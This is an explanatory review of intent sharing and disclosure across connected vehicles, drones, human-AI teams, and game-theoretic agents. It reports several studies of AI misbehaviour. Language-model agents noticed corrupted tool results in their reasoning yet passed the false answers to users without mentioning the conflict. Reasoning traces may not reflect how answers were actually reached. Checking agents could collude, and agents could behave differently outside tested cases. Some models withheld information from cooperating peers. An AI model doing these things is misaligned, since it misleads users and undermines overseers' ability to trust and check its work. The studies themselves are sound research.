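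Inferred intentions are less dependable than disclosed ones. The system recognised 89% of the cases in which a human driver was about to enter the junction, but only 66% of aggressive drivers. In the hardest test, most human drivers were aggressive, and some made abrupt manoeuvres such as setting off and then braking. The share of vehicles in collisions reached 8.42%, compared with 0.10% in similarly heavy traffic without these manoeuvres. The automated cars were still exchanging their intentions, but they could only infer what the human drivers were about to do.

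A more cautious system can also avoid collisions, but traffic moves more slowly. In the main test, an earlier controller from another research group had no collisions. However, only 92.6% of vehicles got through the junction, and they took an average of 52.9 seconds instead of 35.3.

Sabet's results with aircraft that do not cooperate suggest that good sensing and local planning can achieve much of the benefit without messages. In one simulation at 50 drones per square kilometre, drones that relied on flight plans agreed before take-off or changed centrally had 42 conflicts with such aircraft. Adding local planning reduced this to 6. Adding messages between the drones reduced it to zero, because they no longer got in each other's way while avoiding the intruder. At higher densities, the drones again faced a trade-off between traffic flow and separation.

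### Plans that change

A driver can announce a plan honestly and then have to abandon it. Suppose the car in front announces that it will hold 25 metres per second but brakes for a pedestrian after one second. After three seconds, a follower that predicts the car's position from the plan will be wrong by 8 metres, the same error as if it had assumed constant speed. Having the plan leaves the follower worse off only if it relied on the plan to drive closer, or if it keeps using the plan after its own sensors show the braking.

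The warning system at Mcity has a similar weakness. It can rule out a conflict only if the approaching car stays within its announced limits. Narrow limits save the waiting driver more time, but the approaching car is more likely to break them. Wang and colleagues set the limits after recording the same manoeuvre several times, which is much easier than predicting what a driver will do on an unfamiliar road.

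One safeguard is to let plans expire. When the last plan expires, the Mcity system again assumes that the approaching car may do anything it physically can. In Sabet's protocol, plans and commitments expire. A drone without fresh information allows for more uncertainty about its neighbours and relies less on what they have agreed. If drones still come too close, a separate collision avoidance system takes over. This puts into practice FAME's requirement that every vehicle operate competently whatever the others do.

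Falling back in this way reduces traffic flow. At 150 drones per square kilometre, severe communication problems cut the number of completed operations from 853 to 507 an hour. The drones also used their collision avoidance systems slightly more often, 717 times instead of 682. Even machines that can manage without messages therefore perform worse when communication fails, and their designers have to make sure that they slow down before they become less safe.

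### False messages

Other senders may lie. Engineers usually deal with forged messages by having each device sign what it sends. The signature lets a receiver check which device sent the message and whether anyone has altered it. Timestamps and sequence numbers help receivers reject genuine messages that someone has recorded and resent.

Sabet simulated drones with and without such checks. In one scenario, drones with the checks rejected 166,744 forged messages and accepted none, while drones without them accepted 163,874. Drones with the checks also rejected 161,082 resent old messages, while those without them accepted 159,170. Accepting a false message is a safety risk because a drone may then treat another as having given way when it has not.

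However, a message with a valid signature can still be false, because a properly registered car may have a faulty sensor or its owner may have tampered with it. Receivers therefore also need plausibility checks, which compare a message with earlier messages, the laws of physics and what their own sensors detect.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) uses VeReMi, a public dataset of simulated false messages, to test detection methods. The messages include random positions, random speeds, positions shifted by a fixed distance, and correct information that the sender has deliberately delayed. Some are easier to detect than others. If a car travelling at 25 metres per second reports its position ten times a second, the positions should be about 2.5 metres apart, so a sudden jump of 40 metres is suspicious. A fixed shift doesn't change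 the distances between positions, so to detect it a receiver has to compare the reported position with its own radar or camera data.

Corrupted satellite positioning can also make an honest sender's messages false. In Sabet's simulations, some drones checked the quality of position data and became more cautious when it was poor. On average, they wrongly concluded that the way was clear 8,478 fewer times than drones that planned locally without messages or these safeguards. The cautious drones handled less traffic in some conditions because they refused to act on doubtful information.

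A false plan is harder to expose than a false position, because it describes something that has not happened yet. A receiver can reject a plan that a car could not physically follow. Otherwise it has to wait to see whether the car follows the plan. If the car doesn't, the receiver can't easily tell whether the driver lied or changed her mind. In either case, the safest response is to stop relying on the plan as soon as the car departs from it.

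### No crash data from public roads

None of these studies reports whether intent sharing has reduced crashes on public roads. Wang and colleagues used public highways only to measure how many messages arrived. At Mcity, they had the approaching car drive in the next lane so nobody would be hurt if the waiting driver pulled out too late. The other crash figures come from simulations or, in the Clemson study, from a real car following a simulated one.

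Field evidence will be hard to collect while few vehicles share their plans, because both vehicles in an encounter need the equipment. If 10% of vehicles have it and they meet at random, 1% of encounters will be between two equipped vehicles. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues noted in 2025 that intent sharing was optional in the standards from SAE and its European counterpart ETSI, so even two connected cars may not exchange plans.

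Crashes are also rare. To be reasonably confident that intent sharing had halved them, researchers would need roughly 50 crashes among vehicles without it and 25 among vehicles that drove the same distance with it. They could get results sooner by counting near misses, such as sudden braking, but these counts could be misleading if vehicles that share plans also drive closer together. Those vehicles might brake suddenly less often but have less room to stop when a plan turns out to be wrong.

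## Does disclosing more to people make human-AI teams safer?

An automated car can receive a new plan from another vehicle 20 times a second and use all of it. A person has to notice a message, understand it and decide whether to believe it, often while doing something else. Disclosure can still help people in ways that it can't help a machine, because an agent's reasons may show them that the agent has misunderstood the task. But disclosure can also distract people or persuade them to accept a mistake.

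Most of the evidence comes from people supervising AI agents rather than from encounters between strangers on a road. In a typical experiment, an AI agent recommends a plan, and a person with the final say accepts or rejects it.

### What the agent is doing, why, and what it expects

Many of these experiments use a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, define transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand an agent's intentions, performance, plans and reasoning. They divide the information into three levels, adapted from Endsley's levels of awareness:

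1. What the agent is doing: its current state, goals and proposed actions.
2. Why it is doing this: its reasoning and the constraints it has taken into account.
3. What it expects to happen: the likely results, the chance of success, and how uncertain these predictions are.

Suppose the car on the slip road had an external screen. At level 1 it could show the driver that the car is about to move in ahead of her, and at level 2 that its lane ends in 150 metres. At level 3 it could show the expected gap, with a warning that the planner's prediction that she will slow down is uncertain. She has six seconds, so she would hardly have time to read all this and watch the road.

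The model allows for such cases because its levels are separate kinds of information that don't have to build on each other as Endsley's do. Someone in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected result. That sounds sensible, but nobody had tested it, as Bhaskara (2017) noted in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*.

Transparency isn't meant to make people trust an agent more. Chen and colleagues want trust to match the agent's reliability, so information about an unreliable agent should lower it. They sort people's decisions as follows:

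| The agent's advice | What the person does | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts it | Proper use |
| Right | Overrides it | Disuse |
| Wrong | Overrides it and chooses correctly | Proper disuse, or correct rejection |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Misuse, also called over-reliance |
| Wrong | Overrides it but makes another mistake | Error |

### Awareness, workload, trust, reliance and harm

A display makes a team safer only if it changes what people do, but much of the research measures awareness, using questions like those in SAGAT, or workload and trust, usually using questionnaires. Researchers measure correct reliance by counting how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Harm matters most for safety, but simulator experiments can't measure it directly.

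A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which people guided a convoy through a simulated city while an agent sometimes recommended a new route. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw the reason, such as dense fog, and a third saw the reason and the age of the report.

People who saw the reason for a recommendation accepted wrong advice less often than those who saw only the recommendation. Adding the age of the report cancelled this benefit. The group that accepted the least wrong advice also reported the least trust and found the system harder to use. The differences in trust were small, but a designer relying on the questionnaires would probably have chosen a display that led people to accept more wrong advice.

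People can also rely on an agent correctly more often and still be less safe, because accepting wrong advice can do much more harm than rejecting right advice. Suppose an agent gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are right, and people accept 80% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. A more detailed display raises these figures to 90% and 50%. People now accept eight more pieces of right advice and two more pieces of wrong advice, so they make six more correct decisions overall. But if rejecting right advice wastes a minute and accepting wrong advice wastes an hour, the new display saves eight minutes and loses two hours.

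### Supervising several unmanned vehicles

The best-known test of the model is encouraging. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked people to direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, each block at a different level of transparency. The agent's first choice was wrong in three missions per block because of outside information, such as new intelligence or the commander's intentions.

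At the lowest level, people saw only the plans. At the next, they also saw the agent's reasons, such as each vehicle's speed and capabilities. At the highest, they also saw what the agent was uncertain about, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The first two columns of results below use the percentages Bhaskara reports. The last column combines them, given that the agent was right in five of eight missions.

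| What people saw | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Someone who always accepted the agent's first choice would have been right 62.5% of the time. With the fullest display, people therefore corrected many of the agent's mistakes while still accepting most of its good advice. Giving reasons helped whether the advice was right or wrong. Information about uncertainty helped people reject wrong advice but made little difference when the advice was right. Neither workload nor response time increased.

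People trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display than with plans alone, even though more than a third of its advice was wrong. This looks like poor calibration, but *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019) suggests that people find an imperfect agent useful if they can see its limits.

A larger experiment with a similar task was less encouraging. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports on 131 students who each completed 200 missions, half with a simple display and half with a detailed one. On each mission, they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles. Software recommended one, and its recommendation was right 75% of the time. The detailed display showed how the software scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it took into account.

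With the detailed display, the students accepted right advice more often (p < 0.001), decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the software more. But they were no better at rejecting wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the software in general. The article cites a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency reduced correct rejections and left people less able to tell right advice from wrong.

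The source of the mistakes may explain part of the difference. In the 2016 experiment, the information behind the agent's recommendation was always accurate, and when the agent was wrong, it was because it lacked something the person knew. An operator who had just read an intelligence report could see that the agent's reasons left it out. In the 2024 experiment, the software had left out a condition or miscalculated its effect, and the detailed display repeated the mistake. Students had to find it by comparing the display with the map and a list of alerts, and some of the mistakes didn't change which vehicle was better.

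### What a review of 17 experiments found

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched for experiments in safety-critical fields and found 17 that met their criteria. About half were military. Overall, transparency tended to help, and it rarely made the work more demanding. Only two experiments found an increase in workload.

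This makes sense if a display saves people mental work. For example, a chart that shows how rain affects each vehicle gives people more information, but they no longer have to work out the effect themselves.

The benefits were clearest when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it and could step in, and less clear when they could only watch. In one experiment, participants who monitored a self-driving vehicle did not become more aware of the situation when the vehicle disclosed more.

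Three experiments with licensed nuclear plant operators suggest that where information appears also matters. In the first two, the displays showed automatic activity next to the components it affected, and the operators reported less workload and responded faster to faults. Their awareness improved only in the second, where spoken messages explained what had failed and why. In the third, an agent ran the whole plant and separate screens showed its activities. The operators' awareness did not improve, and they noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked its systems less often. Watching the agent may have drawn their attention away from the plant.

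The evidence also has practical limits. Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Barnes and colleagues, whose laboratory developed the transparency model, add that its tests used separate decisions, each a "frozen slice of time". Unlike in a real operation, a mistake in one mission didn't carry over into the next.

### Goals without beliefs

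Telling people less worked better in a version of Blocks World for Teams, the game in which people and software agents fetch coloured blocks in a set order. In 2016, researchers made the blue blocks heavy, so that one player had to hold the door open while another carried the block out. The agents could send messages about their beliefs, which covered the environment, such as where a yellow block was or which rooms an agent had visited, and about their goals, which covered their own tasks, such as which block an agent was about to deliver.

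The researchers first ran 360 games with two software agents and no people. Sharing goals saved much more time than sharing beliefs on the map that needed the most cooperation, and sharing both was slightly better. Sharing goals helped mainly by preventing duplicated work, because an agent could move on to the next block as soon as it learned that the other had found the current one.

Then 12 people each played three games with two software agents:

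| What the person heard about | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Goals and beliefs | 4.92 minutes |
| Only goals, meaning news that would change what the person should do next | 4.36 minutes |
| Only blocks that had been delivered | 4.72 minutes |

Teams were about 34 seconds faster when the person heard only about goals than when she also heard about beliefs, a statistically significant difference. This supports the main finding, at least for the one map and 12 people tested. The other differences were not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that hearing about goals is better than hearing almost nothing.

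The researchers attributed the result to information overload, but they measured only completion time. Each person directed a software agent that searched the rooms by itself, so the person may have had little use for the locations of blocks. Irrelevant messages could have wasted a few seconds without overloading anyone.

An agent can also disclose what it thinks the person is trying to do. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025) compared an agent that never showed the goals it thought the person might have with one that always showed them and one that showed them on request. The information made the collaboration feel better but did not significantly improve performance. Another experiment used a partner built on a language model. When the agent could reason about the person's thoughts, people felt that they understood it better and that it understood them, but the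 teams did no better. Most participants thought talking to the agent made their work harder.

### Explanations that persuade

Explanations can make people accept bad advice, which is a more serious objection than overload. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* on three sets of tasks, using an AI system about as accurate as the participants. People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone. Explanations did not add to this benefit, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

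This result casts doubt on earlier studies in which explanations seemed to help. In those studies, the AI alone was more accurate than both the people and the teams. Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time and a person 70%. An explanation that persuades her to accept all the AI's answers raises her score to 90%, even though she is no better at spotting mistakes and may even stop catching the few she used to catch.

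The problem persists with language models. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation, including a model's reasoning trace (the working it writes out before answering) and explanations it wrote afterwards. Both made people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct. The participants couldn't check the answers, so the study gives little evidence about people who can look something up or run a test. But many people use language models for questions they can't check themselves.

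Reasoning traces may be especially persuasive because they look like a record of how the model reached its answer. According to the same study, there is evidence that they don't faithfully represent the model's computations.

Research on whole teams also gives reason for caution. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, summarises evidence from meta-analysis that human-AI teams tend to do worse than AI alone at judgements and decisions, but tend to benefit from working together when creating content. This evidence doesn't compare teams that had more information with teams that had less, so it doesn't show that disclosure causes the losses. The pattern also depends on how good the AI is compared with the people, so older results may not hold for current models. Even a team that makes more mistakes than the AI alone could be safer if the person catches the most dangerous ones.

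### Doubts that never reach the user

Agents built on language models can also fail to tell users what they most need to know. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models three tools: web search, a second language model acting as an assistant, and a program that runs code. They then inserted plausible mistakes into the tools' results.

On average, the models adopted more than a third of the corrupted results from each tool, and 68.0% of those from web search. The false results often replaced correct answers that the models gave without tools. In their reasoning, models sometimes questioned a result and even stated the right answer, but they still passed the false information on to the user and rarely mentioned the conflict.

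In these cases, seeing the reasoning would have given users a useful warning that the final answer left out. This complicates the case against showing reasoning traces, because the same trace can contain both a genuine doubt and a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. A short note that two sources disagree would probably serve most users better than the whole trace.

Long tasks make such doubts harder to find. Magentic-UI, an interface for agents that operate a web browser, lets users edit the agent's plan before it starts, take over the browser and approve important steps such as payments. But users have to find a mistake before they can correct it, as *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) points out. The paper studied how 12 people checked an agent's work, then tested three kinds of summary with 12 people: a flowchart, a summary with citations, and one organised around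 the task specification. A trace that lists only actions leaves out what the agent did not do, which the paper notes users may also need to know. This includes sources the agent never opened and information it looked for but couldn't find.

The agent may also change while people are supervising it. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, argue that people and AI agents can share an awareness of the situation while the people lose effective oversight. An agent may revise its plan during a task, and an update may change its abilities or instructions between tasks. A user who understood an earlier explanation may therefore expect the wrong behaviour. This argument is theoretical, but the problem it describes can't be tested in experiments with separate, fixed decisions.

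### Information that people can check

Disclosure seems to work better when it gives people something to check than when it only gives them a reason to agree. *PaperTrail* (2026), which presents a tool for linking a language model's claims to evidence in scientific papers, cites research by Kim and colleagues that found explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources that people could verify reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported appropriate reliance on right ones.

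Stated uncertainty can have a similar effect, depending on what people can do with it. In the 2024 experiment with unmanned vehicles, half of the students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant a 90% or a 60% chance of being right. When confidence was lower, they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, so they gained nothing overall.

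A label like this is hard to use. The software gave highly confident and less confident advice about equally often, and a student who accepted all of it would be right 75% of the time. A student who accepted the highly confident advice and rejected the rest would be right 90% of the time on the former and 40% on the latter, or 65% overall. The label helps only if it prompts the student to check the less confident advice and she finds mistakes in it.

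A confidence label is easier to use if low confidence means the advice is probably wrong. The article contrasts its results with an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots received advice about ice on their aircraft. When the system had low confidence, it was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting its advice was usually correct. The pilots who received confidence information were less likely to follow wrong advice.

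In the 2016 experiment, the uncertainty was about something specific. An operator warned that the effect of fog is uncertain knows what to check, whereas from "60% confident" she knows only that she should check something. This may be why disclosing uncertainty improved correct rejections so much more in the 2016 experiment, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

Designers can also encourage people to think before they accept an AI's answer. According to *PaperTrail*, removing direct answers or marking uncertain words reduces over-reliance, but it often takes more time and doesn't reliably improve appropriate reliance. People may reject more advice, including advice that would have helped.

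How people use the extra time probably matters. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), people worked with a language model whose answers contained planted misinformation. Those who relied on it least tended to read the task carefully at the start, check the model's answer and then work more independently. Some who relied on it heavily also hesitated and asked follow-up questions, but they asked the same model and eventually accepted its answer.

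This suggests asking people to check an answer against something other than the model, such as the original task or a source. The study observed people's habits and didn't test such a prompt, so careful readers may also have differed in other ways. This checking might suit a programmer who reviews a coding agent's work at the end of the day, but the driver at the merge has no time for it. A clear signal that the car is about to move in front of her would probably help her more than an explanation.

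## Does disclosure help when interests differ?

In most of the experiments so far, the partners wanted the same result, and nobody gained when a person accepted bad advice. The driver and the automated car's passenger both want a smooth merge, but each would rather be in front. When interests differ like this, an agent may use what its partner discloses against that partner, and may have a reason to mislead it.

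### When more information can't hurt

When several agents share one goal and can take in information without effort, learning a new fact can't worsen the best result they can achieve, because they can agree to ignore it and act as before. The best result improves if the fact helps them choose better actions. For example, two ambulance crews from the same hospital lose nothing by learning that a bridge is closed.

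The argument covers only the best achievable result, so the ambulances could still do worse in practice if only one of them acted on the news. The argument also assumes that processing information takes no effort, which is often untrue of people.

In *Positive value of information in games*, Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues (2003) extend the argument to agents with separate payoffs. They consider games in which, once the agents have the information, a single outcome gives every agent its highest possible payoff. They prove that this outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. No agent does better in any equilibrium with less information.

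They also show that the condition is necessary in one sense. If the possible payoffs force a trade-off between the agents, there is some game with those payoffs in which at least one agent does better when the agents know less.

### Two drivers and a patrol car

This example shows how information can hurt everyone. Two drivers meet where two lanes become one. Each can cooperate by taking turns or defect by pushing in. A patrol car watches the merge on half the days (state G) and is absent on the other half (state B).

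| What the drivers do | Payoffs in state G | Payoffs in state B |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 each | 4 each |
| One defects | 0 for the defector, 4 for the other | 6 for the defector, 0 for the other |
| Both defect | 0 each | 1 each |

Suppose neither driver knows whether the patrol car is there. If the other driver cooperates, cooperating is worth 4, while defecting is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 6 = 3. If the other driver defects, cooperating is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, and defecting is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. Cooperating is better in both cases, so both drivers cooperate and each expects 4.

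Now suppose a navigation app announces each morning whether the patrol car is there. In state G, nothing changes. In state B, each driver does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. Each driver's expected payoff is now ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5, which makes both worse off than without the information, even though it is accurate and free.

If both drivers cared about their combined payoff, the announcement would do no harm. In state B they would get 8 together if both cooperated, 6 if one defected and 2 if both did, so they would keep taking turns.

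A warning can also be too unreliable to do harm. If *q* is the probability of state B, defecting against a cooperative driver is worth 6*q*, so cooperation holds as long as *q* is below two thirds. A forecast that is right 60% of the time never pushes *q* that high, but one that is right 90% of the time does, and it leaves the drivers with an average payoff of 2.45, slightly less than they would get with a perfect forecast.

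The drivers can't rely on each other to stay ignorant, because each gains by finding out:

| Who knows the state | First driver expects | Second driver expects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 4 |
| Only the first | 5 | 2 |
| Only the second | 2 | 5 |
| Both | 2.5 | 2.5 |

*The positive value of information* (Neyman, 1991) shows that a player who learns more is never worse off when the situations with and without the extra information are placed inside one larger game. Game theorists have often remarked that extra information can hurt even the only player who receives it, but Neyman objects that this conclusion comes from comparing the equilibria of two different games. The table fits his result, since a driver who alone learns the state gains 1 and the other driver loses 2.

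Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, found a similar gap between private and public benefits in markets. Suppose one farmer will harvest 100 sacks if the summer is wet and nothing if it is dry, and the reverse is true for her neighbour. Before they know the weather, they can agree to split the harvest, which guarantees each of them 50 sacks. If someone announces the weather before they agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. Before the announcement, each farmer still expects 50 sacks on average, but now risks having none.

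Hirshleifer concludes that a community of such cautious people would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had finished trading. His conclusion changes if people can adjust what they produce. Farmers who learn that a drought is coming can plant a different crop, and the gain from switching may outweigh the lost insurance. Much of what connected vehicles share is useful in the same way, because a driver who hears about a blocked lane can take another road.

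### Why secrets can lead to fights

Secrecy can do far more harm than a bad merge. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders go to war when fighting harms both sides and they could agree on the same outcome without fighting.

Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100. Country A would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. A expects 60 − 10 = 50 from war and B expects 40 − 10 = 30, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70 to war.

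Now suppose A's strength comes from a secret weapon, and B thinks A has only a 30% chance of winning. B expects 70 − 10 = 60 from war and will concede at most 40. A won't accept less than 50, so they fight.

A could tell B how strong it is, but B has little reason to believe A, since a weak country would make the same claim to get more territory. This combination of private information and a reason to misrepresent it is the first of Fearon's two main explanations for war. It is also the best argument for disclosing information in a form the other side can check.

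His second explanation is that one side may have a reason to break the agreement later. Disclosure doesn't solve this problem, because both countries could know everything about each other's armies and still not trust each other's promises.

### Cheap talk and evidence

Economists call messages "cheap talk" if they cost nothing to send and the receiver can't check them. Such messages work well between agents with the same goal, because neither gains by lying. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) describes a shopkeeper who knows whether a product is defective but profits from any sale. Because he might recommend it either way, a customer may refuse even a sound product, and both miss a sale they would have wanted.

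A guarantee can make his advice more believable, because he now loses money if he sells a defective product. Evidence can work even better. If the shopkeeper can prove what he knows, he may end up disclosing everything, through a process called unravelling. Suppose products have a quality from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and buyers pay according to the quality they expect:

1. If nobody discloses, buyers expect the average quality, 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 can get more by proving it.
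2. Buyers now know that a silent seller has a 1, 2 or 3, and expect 2. The seller with a 3 discloses.
3. Silence now means 1 or 2, so the seller with a 2 discloses as well.
4. The only seller left has a 1, and buyers know it.

Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, trace this reasoning to papers that Grossman and Milgrom published in 1981. They also note that it can fail if disclosure is expensive, or if some buyers don't realise that silence is suspicious or think the seller has no evidence. In their own analysis, the informed party gains nothing by revealing everything. For example, if a customer proves exactly how much she would pay, a monopolist can charge her that amount.

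Unravelling can also fail when the receiver has only a few possible actions. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A buyer will buy the product if she expects a quality of at least ½, and will add an extra if she expects at least ¾. Suppose the seller profits only from the extra. He can prove that the quality is at least ½ and say no more. The average quality is then ¾, so she buys both. With full information, she would have declined the extra in half of these cases.

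Every message in this example is true. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, and the best one for the buyer, but the seller doesn't have to choose it. A driver who can only make room or stay put is in a similar position to the buyer. A car could truthfully tell her that its lane ends "within 300 metres", whether it had 50 metres left or 290.

### Disclosing on condition

Even an agent that could prove what it knows may fear that its partner will exploit the information. To prove its strength, country A might have to show B its secret weapon, which would help B prepare against it. In 2023, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton proposed a remedy called conditional disclosure, in which an agent commits to revealing its private information only if the other agent has made a suitable commitment of its own. For example, A could reveal its strength only if B is already committed to dividing the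 territory according to the true odds. Under certain conditions, this lets agents reach efficient agreements without a mediator.

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* that the scheme requires agents to show each other their models' source code. They consider this impractical in many cases and propose a less demanding exchange. Each agent announces only what it would do in the current situation, sees the others' proposals, and decides whether to commit. If every agent commits, the system carries out the proposals. If any agent refuses, they all choose their actions freely.

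In state B of the patrol example, both drivers could propose taking turns and then commit to it. If one driver refused, the other would no longer be bound either, so refusing would bring no advantage. Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium under this arrangement. But the arrangement requires a way to enforce the commitments, and on an ordinary road nothing stops a driver from agreeing and then pushing in.

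### Programs that read each other

State B is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Computer programs can escape it in a way people can't, because they can read each other's code before choosing. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) builds on *program equilibrium*, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player submits a program that receives the other player's code. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

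The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's code with its own and cooperates only if the two are identical. Two copies get 4 each in state B. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither player switches. With these programs, the announcement about the patrol car would no longer hurt anyone.

This program is brittle because it defects against a program that differs by one space. A more flexible program cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit this program, but it isn't obvious what two copies will do against each other. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, which depends on what the other can prove.

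The two copies cooperate if they can search for long enough. If a proof of their cooperation exists, both will find it and cooperate, and the proof system can establish this. Löb's theorem states that a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. A proof that the copies cooperate therefore exists.

Whether a program needs proof to cooperate or proof to defect affects the outcome. Duclaux and colleagues settle an open question about a more trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. When it plays against the cautious program above, the trusting program cooperates and the cautious one defects.

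They also study programs that see only part of each other. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency increased the amount of cooperation that could last in equilibrium. It also increased the amount that emerged when successful programs spread through a population. (Cooperation between agents isn't always good for others, since agents that are supposed to check each other could use it to collude.)

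One of their theorems shows that transparency makes no difference to which outcomes can last if each player can change what their program does without changing the information the other program receives. Testing an agent on a fixed set of cases has this weakness, because the agent could behave differently in every other case. Similarly, a car maker that published a polite merging rule would achieve little if it could secretly install a ruder one.

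Reading real code has also proved difficult. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), the best programs in a 2013 tournament ignored their opponents' code, because analysing it was so unreliable. The organisers of a later tournament instead gave programs a safe way to simulate each other.

Language models may be better at reading strategies. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models submitted Python programs for repeated games, and some programs analysed the opponent's code and adapted to it. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, players write their strategies in ordinary prose, which a language model then interprets. This avoids the problem of small differences in code, but the players depend on the interpreter to read both strategies fairly. A published strategy also doesn't reveal how a language model would act outside the game, because the model's behaviour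 depends on billions of numerical weights that nobody can read like a program.

### When honest advice lowers the total

Commitments that make communication more honest can still lower the agents' combined payoff. Geffner proves this with an example that fits a technician advising a customer about a broken appliance. The appliance is equally likely to be repairable or not, and only the technician knows which. He earns more from selling a replacement.

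| State of the appliance | Customer replaces it | Customer has it repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond repair | Technician 4, customer 4 | Technician 0, customer 0 |
| Repairable | Technician 4, customer 0 | Technician 0, customer 2 |

Without commitments, the customer can't trust the advice. She replaces the appliance anyway, because a replacement is worth 2 to her on average, compared with 1 for a repair. The technician gets 4, so their combined payoff is 6.

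Now both can make binding promises at the same time, before the technician inspects the appliance. One possible equilibrium works as follows:

1. The technician promises to throw away 5 if she replaces an appliance that was repairable.
2. She promises to throw away 12 in the same case.
3. Recommending an unnecessary replacement would now leave him with 4 − 5 = −1, so he gives honest advice.
4. She follows it. He expects 2 and she expects 3, for a total of 5.

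Nobody throws any money away, because the case their promises cover never happens. The total falls because the customer prefers a repair, which creates less value than a replacement in this example (2 instead of 4).

The technician would like to return to the old arrangement but can't do so alone. If he changed his promise, she would stop listening to him. Because of her own promise, always replacing the appliance would then cost her 4 on average, while always repairing it would earn her 1. He would have to pay her at least 5 to choose the replacement, which is more than the 4 he would earn from it.

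This result isn't guaranteed, since another equilibrium still gives them 6. The order of the commitments also matters. If the technician commits first and the customer sees his promise, their total can't fall below 6. If the customer commits first, Geffner proves that some equilibrium always achieves the highest possible total, but the worst one may still be below the original level. These are commitments to payments, not to disclosure, although here they make the advice honest.

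### Withholding with nothing to gain

In the examples so far, agents withheld information because they gained by it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether language models would share information when they lost nothing by doing so. Ten copies of the same model worked in a simulated company for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four out of 100 pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory listed who held each piece. Agents could send as many messages as they liked, and they kept a copy of anything they shared.

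Every agent had instructions to cooperate and maximise the whole system's revenue. An agent earned revenue for each completed task it submitted, but nothing for sharing. The best policy was to ask for everything needed, answer every request and submit finished tasks. A program that did this completed 204 tasks.

OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many, while the smaller o3-mini completed 50%. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the job at a time. In one version, the system sent all the necessary requests, so the agents mainly had to share. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask and submit.

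| Model | Normal conditions | Automatic requests (tests sharing) | Automatic sharing (tests asking and submitting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

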